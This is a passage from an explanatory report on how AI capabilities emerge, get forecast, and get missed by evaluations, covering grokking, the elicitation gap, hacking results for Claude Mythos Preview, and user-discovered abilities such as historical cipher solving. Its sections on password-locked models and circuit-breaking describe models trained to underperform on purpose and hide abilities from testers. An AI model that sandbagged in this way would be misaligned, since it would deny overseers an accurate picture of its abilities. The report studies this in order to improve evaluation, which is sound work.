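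The measures divided training into three phases. The network memorized its examples in the first 1,400 passes. The general method then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while the network's ordinary error on both old and new pairs stayed flat. Performance on new pairs suddenly improved only in the last phase, which ran to about pass 14,000, as training removed the memorized answers. A test at pass 9,000 would have shown no sign of progress, although most of the method had already formed.

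Nanda and colleagues could not have used these measures to warn of the jump in advance. They found the five frequencies by analyzing the finished network, and only then looked for them in its earlier states. They also acknowledged that they had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, describes this order of work as typical. Nanda and colleagues also needed a great deal of manual work to understand just one mechanism, and a large model contains far more mechanisms than this network.

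### Attempts to predict an ability in advance

Snell and colleagues tried to predict emergence without looking inside the model. They used *fine-tuning*, which is added training on examples of a particular task. A model that performs at chance when its prompt contains a few examples may do better after fine-tuning. The more examples a developer uses, the weaker the model that can leave the floor. Snell and colleagues described this shift with the equation

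$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $E$ is the general prediction error at which the ability begins to appear. The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ come from fitting the equation to the results. Setting $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted $E$ for models that have had no fine-tuning.

Researchers fitted an equation to predict when abilities would emerge, using checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that performed at or near chance on four standard tests. They compared the predictions with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and all four predictions were close to the true point of emergence. To find out how early they could predict emergence, they repeated the work with progressively weaker checkpoints. On MMLU, a broad exam, they could predict the ability from models trained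 with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for commonsense questions.

Predicting an ability up to four times the current compute ahead is useful if the next model stays within that range, but it would not have covered the gap between the two largest versions of GPT-3. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts, which used models with a thousandth of the compute but covered abilities that had already begun to appear. Snell and colleagues also knew in advance that larger models would succeed on their four tests. In a harder trial, they predicted that LLaMA 2 would begin solving difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because the largest version had only 70 billion.

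For a dangerous ability, developers would also need good training examples of the task. They might be able to collect these for individual skills, but Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well when a model has to combine many skills.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) scored how well signals inside a model forecast a new ability. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds and tried to predict when they would develop *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. For example, after seeing "A B", the model predicts B when A comes up again. Models usually first develop a simpler component that attends to the previous word. Its appearance gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15 percent of the run. A rule based on the model's overall error ranked the runs equally well but gave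 only 50 steps of warning, so it was mainly detecting the jump as it happened.

Howe then applied the rule to new models without changing it further. For each model, the rule forecast a 300-step window in which the ability would appear. The ability appeared within that window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule also gave no false alarms on models that Howe had trained so that they could not develop induction, for example because their data contained no repetition. But when Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous word was useful for another reason, the rule gave a false alarm on all ten models that could not learn induction. Requiring a second, behavioral sign removed these false alarms.

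The timing also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Halving it more than doubled the wait between the warning and the ability. A proportional rule held up better, with the warning coming at about 84 percent of the time to emergence across 80 runs. These are the most convincing advance predictions so far, because Howe recorded the rule before seeing the new results and counted the failures. They apply only to very small models and to an ability whose precursor other researchers had already identified, and nobody has identified a comparable precursor for helping a novice make a weapon.

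### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected partners, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and finding a flaw in a program has a lot in common with ordinary coding. If the claim is right, though, a developer can't rely on its training plans to predict a model's dangerous abilities.

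The largest difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came in a test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was accurate, but the company had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since February 24, so its public description of what its models could do was already out of date when it appeared.

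The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a smaller difference. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

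Steady improvement could explain both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies about 95.3 percent accuracy per step and a 22 percent chance of completing all 32. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies about 97.6 percent accuracy and a 46 percent chance. Opus 4.6 would then fail all ten attempts about 9 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's three successes would be slightly fewer than expected. The real steps surely differ in difficulty, so these percentages are only illustrative, but a model can be the first to complete an attack without a break in the underlying trend.

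Chance in a small sample cannot explain a difference of 181 exploits to two. Compounding might explain it. If an exploit requires 20 steps to succeed, raising the accuracy on each step from 75 to 94 percent would make the exploit work about 90 times as often. That rise in accuracy would still be a big improvement between two models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the improvement a "step-change."

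Anthropic also combined many test results into one measure of general capability and compared its recent rate of progress with the earlier rate. Recent progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the company divided the two periods. The estimate relies on a small number of models, and few of the tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. It supports a real acceleration in general ability, but it cannot show whether the model's hacking skill grew gradually during training or appeared all at once. Finding that out would have required running the exploit test on checkpoints from the training run.

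### ARC-AGI-3

The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows an even larger change over eight months. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, the foundation verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Astra's scores on the two setups differed by almost 30 points, so a single score is a poor measure of what the model could do.

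Scores from two dates are not enough to tell a jump from a steep trend, and a score near zero is weak evidence of how close a model is to succeeding. If the best score had risen smoothly along an S-shaped (logistic) curve from 1 percent in March to 70.3 percent in November, it would have gone from 10 to 50 percent in a little over three months. A developer that tested twice a year could have missed that entire stretch.

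The remedy for late recognition depends on whether an ability improves steeply or appears suddenly. If it improves steeply, a developer can test more often and record partial success. If it can appear within a single training run, the developer also has to test checkpoints during training and test the finished model before its own staff begin using it.

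## The gap between what tests draw out and what a model can do

A developer that tests every checkpoint can still miss a crossing if its tests draw out less than the model can do. For example, the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 drew out less than GPT-6.2 Astra could do. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what an evaluation draws out of a model and what people can get the model to do.

Suppose a model solves 12 percent of a set of hacking tasks when testers simply state each task, 30 percent with a better prompt and 55 percent with tools. The first result was accurate for the plain prompt, but the model can evidently solve at least 55 percent, and a method that nobody has tried may get more. Write $s(m)$ for the score with method $m$, $T$ for the set of methods the testers tried, and $U$ for the larger set open to users. Apart from luck in individual scores,

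$$\max_{m \in T} s(m) \;\le\; \max_{m \in U} s(m)$$

An evaluation measures the best performance that testers get from a model with the methods they try, but a capability threshold concerns the best performance that any method could get. Trying another method can raise the best measured result and never lowers it, so an evaluation gives a lower bound on ability. If the test matches the threshold, a model that passes has crossed it, but when a model fails, the testers know only that the methods they tried did not work.

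*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt, one that does not supply the ability itself, would get it to do so. For translating single words from French, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and they cannot do that by trying prompts one at a time.

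This definition suits a model that people can use only through the developer's service. Someone who has the weights can also train the model further, which makes the set $U$ larger. A model may therefore be below a threshold while its developer keeps the weights secret, and above it once somebody steals or publishes them.

### Ways of drawing out more

The easiest way to draw out more of a model's ability is to write a better prompt. Testers can include a few solved examples, which show the model what kind of answer they want, or ask it to work step by step. Writing out the steps helps because the model can build on each intermediate result. A prompt may still fail if the model refuses dangerous requests, so developers can test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this convenient because developers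 can use one such version to test many abilities, whereas fine-tuning targets one dangerous task at a time.

Tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a web browser make up for specific weaknesses in a model. Agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, runs the model in a loop, returns the results of each action to it, keeps notes, and may divide a task among several copies of the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of publicly ranked harnesses on 89 command-line tasks, in which the same model's success rate ranged from 20 to 80 percent depending on the harness.

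Testers can also let the model try many times and choose among its answers, for example by majority vote. If a model solves a math problem 40 percent of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 percent, the most common of 100 answers will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 45 percent of the time, voting will usually select it. A checker that recognizes correct answers avoids this problem. In programming, the checker can be a set of tests for the finished code.

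More computing time can improve even a single attempt. Developers now train *reasoning models* to write out long reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning to allow. A tester who sets a low limit to save money is measuring a weaker system than the one available to a determined user who pays for more.

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It can bring out an ability that prompts do not reach, but it can also teach the model a new one, so testers have to decide whether the model had the ability before fine-tuning.

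### What an enhancement is worth

A *post-training enhancement* is a technique that makes an already trained model more capable without repeating its main training. All the methods above are examples. They are hard to compare because researchers measure them on different tests, and ten extra points in mathematics may be worth more or less than ten in general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them on a common scale, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If an enhanced model trained with compute $C$ performs as well as an unenhanced one trained with compute $C'$, then

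$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running experiments, and those results often gave only a minimum value for the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It did better than GPT-3 on questions about mathematics, facts and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions was more than 20.

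Most enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, though several of the enhancements made the model much more expensive to run.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
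| Prompting the model to work step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on mathematics, facts and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| Agent software | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and math texts | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Same |

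If the compute behind the largest training runs grows fourfold every year, a fivefold gain is worth about 14 months of growth, and a twentyfold gain about 26 months. Testers who leave out one good enhancement could therefore see only the ability a model would have had more than a year earlier, and recognize a crossed threshold late. Because enhancements are cheap, many people outside the developer can also afford to look for them, and users have sometimes found them first.

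Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the estimates informative as a group. Even as a group, they probably overstate how much a typical technique helps, because researchers tend to publish the techniques that work. Each gain also applies only to the tests used to measure it. The largest in the survey, over 3,900, comes from training GPT-3 to follow instructions and was measured on that skill. The same training brought no improvement on many other language tests.

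The gains from separate enhancements can't simply be multiplied to estimate their combined effect. In one case, adding majority voting to a model fine-tuned on cleaned texts raised the minimum gain on two mathematics tests from over 67 to over 2,000. In science, the same addition raised the estimate only from about 5 to over 6.

Reasoning models came later, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates their gain in a similar way. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to test scores for earlier OpenAI models. It then used the curve to estimate how much training compute such models would need to match the score of o1, the first reasoning model. On a test of PhD-level science questions, o1's improvement over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, was equivalent to using about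 9 times as much training compute. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. For Anthropic's models, training to reason and working longer on answers contributed about equally to the gain.

Epoch AI calls parts of its method "quite suspicious." It had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and it had few data points. The gain also varied across the benchmarks it examined. About a tenth showed essentially no improvement, and the benchmarks on creative writing and on working out where a photograph was taken showed little.

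An enhancement's value may also depend on the model's size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. Switching to the Transformer had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 6 for very small models and by 28 for models trained with a hundred times more compute. The switch happens before training, so it is only an analogy, but Davidson and colleagues noted that step-by-step prompting also tends to help larger models more. Developers have since built some of the enhancements of 2023 into their products. Current models already work step by step and use tools, so adding the gains in the table to a current model's score would count some of them twice. Developers have to measure the remaining gap for each new model.

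### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers don't know the full ability of an ordinary model, so they can't tell how much of it a test has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to get the good answers without the password, using the score with the password as the measure of how much there was to recover.

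They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to hide four realistic abilities: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and explaining the mistake in a piece of code. For the first three, fine-tuning on good demonstrations raised the score close to its level with the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the ability. The multiple-choice exam required a few hundred, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a worked solution. For explaining mistakes, the score rose quickly but never reached its level with the password, probably because the model could not imitate the demonstrations well.

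Training on demonstrations from one category of mathematics also unlocked the others, often even when each category had its own password. But training on a subject in which the researchers had hidden no abilities did little to recover those they had hidden in other subjects. Developers therefore cannot rely on fine-tuning with harmless tasks to expose a dangerous ability that a model has learned to keep separate.

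Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama but often remained far below their full ability, and more demonstrations did not help. This matters in practice because Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge and hacking skill after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If a new model is better than any person or model that could demonstrate the task, its testers may see only part of the improvement.

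Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires no demonstrations. The model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and further training favors the successful ones. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but only if the model's weak behavior already produced good answers fairly often. In mathematics, the weak behavior produced too few successes to build on. One version used 640 attempts per round. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, about 94 percent of rounds that size will contain no successes for the model to learn from.

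In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to recover by combining the password with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is absent. Better prompts still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but a method that directly adjusts the internal activity did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked. They recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it.

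These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do a task well before hiding that ability, which may have left it easy to recover. Unlocking took two to four times as much data when they used tiny models that had been locked from the start of training instead of afterward. A model that underperforms on purpose might also hide an ability in ways much more complicated than a password lock.

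The elicitation methods that worked best needed either expert demonstrations or a reliable way to grade answers. Developers have both for programming. For biological weapons, good demonstrations are scarce and dangerous to collect, and nobody can safely test the answers. A failed attempt to elicit a capability is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks it than it would be in programming.

### Whether training revealed the ability or taught it

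If a model passes a test after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed an ability or created it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's score before training cannot show which happened, because a model with a latent ability and a model with no ability can perform equally badly. The distinction matters for policy because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one takes more information and is more predictable.

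One approach is to measure how few of a model's parameters have to change to bring out an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), earlier work by Donoway and colleagues, fine-tunes only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Adjusting 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting between a few thousand and tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 100 is about one in 70 million, which leaves very little room to store a new skill. However, these percentages are measured against full fine-tuning, so they don't account for any part of an ability that full fine-tuning also misses.

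*Excess description length* measures how much the model learned, in bits. For each training example, let $\ell_i$ be the number of bits needed to specify the right answer, given the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. If the model gives the right answer a probability of one half, this is 1 bit, and if the model is certain of it, 0 bits. Let $L$ be the average for the finished model on new examples. With $n$ training examples,

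$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L\right)$$

Suppose two models begin by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first reaches 0.1 bits after only three examples, so its total loss above that final level is 3 × 1.9, or 5.7 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples, so its loss averages 0.95 bits above the final level, for a total of 9,500 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after, but the first almost certainly had the ability already.

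*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several families of models on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It reports that a few bits from a single example can be enough to unlock much of a latent ability, while teaching a model to perform equally well takes orders of magnitude more bits.

Testers still have to interpret the measure with care. The first few examples may teach a model only the required answer format, so its results improve quickly at first without any new skill. The measure can confirm that an ability was hidden but can't rule one out, because when fine-tuning fails, the model may lack the ability or the training examples may have been poor.

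### Published tests of outdated models

Doctors, lawyers and officials often learn what AI can do from academic papers, and many of these papers test models that are no longer among the best. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They compared the most capable model tested in each paper with the most capable one available at the time. They measured capability on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

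The median paper was 10.45 points behind the best available model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. But fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the others were tested 180 days before publication. In the 746 usable papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Changing the assumed delay from zero to a full year lowered the overall median from 14.84 to 3.83 points. The papers clearly trailed the best models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

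The gap grew by about 4 points a year because developers improved their best models faster than researchers moved to newer ones. In early 2026, researchers still most often chose GPT-4o, which OpenAI had introduced in May 2024.

Few papers described their settings in enough detail to show how hard the researchers had tried to draw out the model's ability. Of 524 full papers on models that could reason at length, 21 percent reported whether reasoning was on. Among those on models that could use tools, about 6 percent reported whether the model had any. Yet an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts presented their conclusions as applying to AI in general. Readers can therefore mistake an older model's failure without tools for a limit of AI in general.

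To illustrate how such choices could compound, Gringras and Salahshoor started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 percent on a programming benchmark, applied nine reductions, such as simpler agent software and no tools, and arrived at 9.9 percent. The estimate is rough because only three of the reductions rest on direct measurements, and each of those measurements also involved switching to an older model. The underlying arithmetic is sound, though, since nine independent choices that each preserve 90 percent of a model's performance together preserve only 39 percent.

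They had also expected papers with negative conclusions to be further behind than papers with positive ones, but found no evidence of this. They did not repeat any of the tests with better models, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change. Anyone who uses this literature to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold should check the date, the model and the settings before giving weight to a failure.

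### Scores that overstate dependable ability

A test can also overstate what a model can do, for example when testers credit the model with results that depend largely on the agent software around it. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, and it found all nine security flaws that they had planted in a program. When they removed the parts they had written by hand, the model confirmed none of the flaws by crashing the program and identified the right line of code for only two. The first score was accurate for the whole system, which an attacker could use, but it does not show that the small model had crossed a threshold by itself.

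A single success also doesn't show that a model is dependable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

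For the best models, much of this drop comes from requiring several right answers in a row. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 88.5 percent of the time. The exam doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the errors, and longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

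How much reliability matters depends on the threshold. Computer attacks are often easy to repeat, so the relevant measure is the best result under strong elicitation, and inconsistent performance is little reassurance. Reliability matters more for automating AI research, because a model has to work for long stretches, and an unnoticed error can spoil everything that follows. A developer that relied on single successes for this threshold could declare a crossing too early. Developers can calculate both the best result and the consistency from the same repeated runs, so reporting both adds almost no work to the evaluation.

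## Abilities discovered after release

After a developer releases a model, many more people explore what it can do. A test team may spend a few weeks trying a few dozen methods, while the model may have millions of users. Some of them look for new ways to use it, and eventually someone finds one that works. Users also run the model so often that very rare behaviors begin to occur every day.

A rare behavior stays rare after somebody has seen it. But when a user posts a prompt that works, anyone can copy it, so an ability that one person in a million had found becomes available to everyone within hours.

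### Rare behavior in large numbers

Suppose a model does something with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. A single test fails to show the behavior with probability $1 - p$, and all $n$ tests fail to show it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1 percent chance of showing the behavior. In 100 million uses after release, it will happen about 100 times. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it before release, the developer would need about 3 million tests.

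The same formula shows how high the rate could still be when tests find no events. A rate $p$ is still plausible if $n$ tests at that rate would produce no events at least 5 percent of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the highest plausible rate, $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 tests with no events, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 occurrences in 100 million uses.

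If a behavior occurs in a fraction $p$ of uses, and users recognize and report a fraction $q$ of those occurrences, the first report comes after about $1/(pq)$ uses on average. If $p$ is one in a million and $q$ is one in a hundred, that is 100 million uses. People who wanted a harmful answer have good reason not to report getting one, so $q$ is probably lowest for the behavior that a developer most needs to hear about.

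A one-in-a-million event may not amount to an ability in any useful sense. If a model gives correct instructions once in a million attempts and wrong ones otherwise, a novice who cannot tell them apart gains nothing. The event matters more if the model knows the answer and normally refuses to give it, because a single failed refusal then reveals an ability the model already had.

### Forecasting from a small sample

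Counting only the tests in which a model misbehaves loses information, because a test in which it nearly misbehaved counts the same as one in which it was very unlikely to. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how close each test came by using a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to that exact query shows the behavior. For a specific harmful sentence, they could calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, without waiting for the model to write the sentence.

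Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few worst ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to grow in a regular way:

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants $c$ and $k$ from the ten highest-scoring queries in a test and extend the line to larger $n$. Suppose the worst query in 10 has a probability of 1 in 100 million, the worst in 100 has 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 100. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros in the denominator. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 1 in 10, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 3, even though none of the first thousand queries would have looked alarming.

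To check the method, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small samples of these queries to forecast the worst query in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72 percent were. A tenfold error is large, but a developer that only counted events would often have counted none. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

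Jones and colleagues forecast results for samples up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. They think their forecasts would hold at that scale, but checking would be too expensive. They also assumed that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers, only more of them. The method therefore accounts for rare outcomes but not for users who invent new kinds of prompts, since those prompts fall outside the distribution that the developer sampled.

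### What users found, and how soon

For a few abilities, both the model's release and the first public report have dates.

| Ability | Model and release | First public report | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better arithmetic by writing out steps | GPT-3, June 2020 | July 2020 | About 1 month |
| A large gain in arithmetic from one added sentence | text-davinci-002, March 2022 | May 2022 | About 2 months |
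| Chess at club level | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, September 2023 | September 2023 | A few days at most |
| Solving a German radio message from 1918 | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 14 days |
| Solving a coded letter from 1809 | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | 27 days |

Step-by-step prompting is the best-known example. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models solved many more word problems if the prompt contained a few examples with the reasoning written out. That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were unnecessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7 to 78.7 percent.

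This result came from text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, though people often describe it as a result about GPT-3 itself. The same sentence raised the original GPT-3's score only from about 3 to about 20 percent. So a modest part of the ability had been available since June 2020, and most of it arrived with the newer model two months before Kojima's paper. According to the writer Gwern Branwen, who has collected early experiments with GPT-3, players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on the model, were already getting it to work through problems in steps by July 2020. Researchers took another year and a half to measure the effect and publish it.

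In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a *completion model*, which continues a text instead of answering as a chat partner. People discovered its skill at chess almost at once. Grant Slatton, a programmer, gave it the beginning of a game record in standard notation and had it write the next move. He estimated its rating at about 1,800, the level of a strong club player. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher then ran a larger set of games and estimated about 1,750, although the model made an illegal move in roughly one game in six. OpenAI's chat models of the time were much worse at chess, so anyone who had tested only those would have concluded that the company's models could barely play.

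OpenAI may have been less surprised than everyone else. That December, its paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* mentioned that GPT-4's training data included chess games by players rated 1,800 or higher. An ability that seems new to the public may be one that a developer deliberately trained into a model and did not think worth announcing.

A chat model's chess skill took longer to find. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and when the blogger Dynomight asked it for moves that autumn, it played badly. It improved considerably when the prompt told it to repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. This discovery came six months after release, though it required only an instruction that anyone could have typed on the first day.

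All these cases come from people who wanted to publish. A criminal who finds a useful prompt keeps it quiet, so the short lags in the table are probably weak evidence of how quickly the public would learn of a harmful ability.

### The ciphers of September 2026

When a new model comes out, many people may try it on the same unsolved problems, as happened with historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), people using general-purpose models solved most of the list in about a month, beginning in mid-September. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, OpenAI publicly released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1.

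Two weeks later, *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) described how the model had deciphered a message of November 27, 1918. The German army's method replaced each letter with a pair of letters and then shuffled the result according to a keyword. Codebreakers already had the right keyword from other messages, but they believed it came into use on December 9. The model suggested that this was why nobody had solved a message sent twelve days earlier. The decoded text reports an English cruiser at Sevastopol and an allied squadron due on the 26th, and the log of HMS Canterbury confirms both.

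Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's marshals. The model had the solution six hours after receiving one prompt and one image. Church told Live Science that a wrong key has practically no chance of producing coherent text that fits the history (*AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*). *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) lists answers that can be checked this way among the features of problems that suit current models. Whether answers can be checked also affects which abilities users discover first, because a user can tell immediately that a cipher has been solved but not whether a plausible recipe for a pathogen works.

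The solutions don't show that the ability began with GPT-6 Astra. Church said that older methods could have solved many of these ciphers, but that they take a lot of work and historians had more important things to do. The letter had been sitting in an online archive, and an earlier model might have solved it too if somebody had asked.

The limited evidence about earlier models is mixed. On February 11, Tomokiyo noted on the blog Cryptiana (2026) that an unnamed AI model had failed a simple puzzle based on factoring a number. In a case study published in June, Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) got GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o to solve some encrypted historical postcards, most of which used simple ciphers. The closest thing to a comparison is in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026). Jaff had spent months asking various models to solve an important cipher, and no earlier model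 produced a solution that Jaff could verify.

Claude Fable 5.1 solved a cipher from a 1653 book in 44 minutes. The cipher consists of two lines of 32 numbers and follows 32 short paragraphs. The model used each number to pick a word from the corresponding paragraph, and the first letters of those words spelled out a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. After *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) mentioned the result, a commenter linked to a document disputing it, but anyone with the book can check the rule. Jaff published the result on August 31, the day before the model's launch, so this discovery came before release. Jaff also thinks other leading models might have solved the cipher, because the clue was simple and part of the achievement was noticing which cipher was worth trying. If Jaff is right, people started looking in mid-September, but the ability may be older.

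### Trying the older models again

To find out whether an ability was new, someone has to give the same task to the models that were already available. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its internal models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in the plane. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma then got the same disproof from GPT-5.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use.

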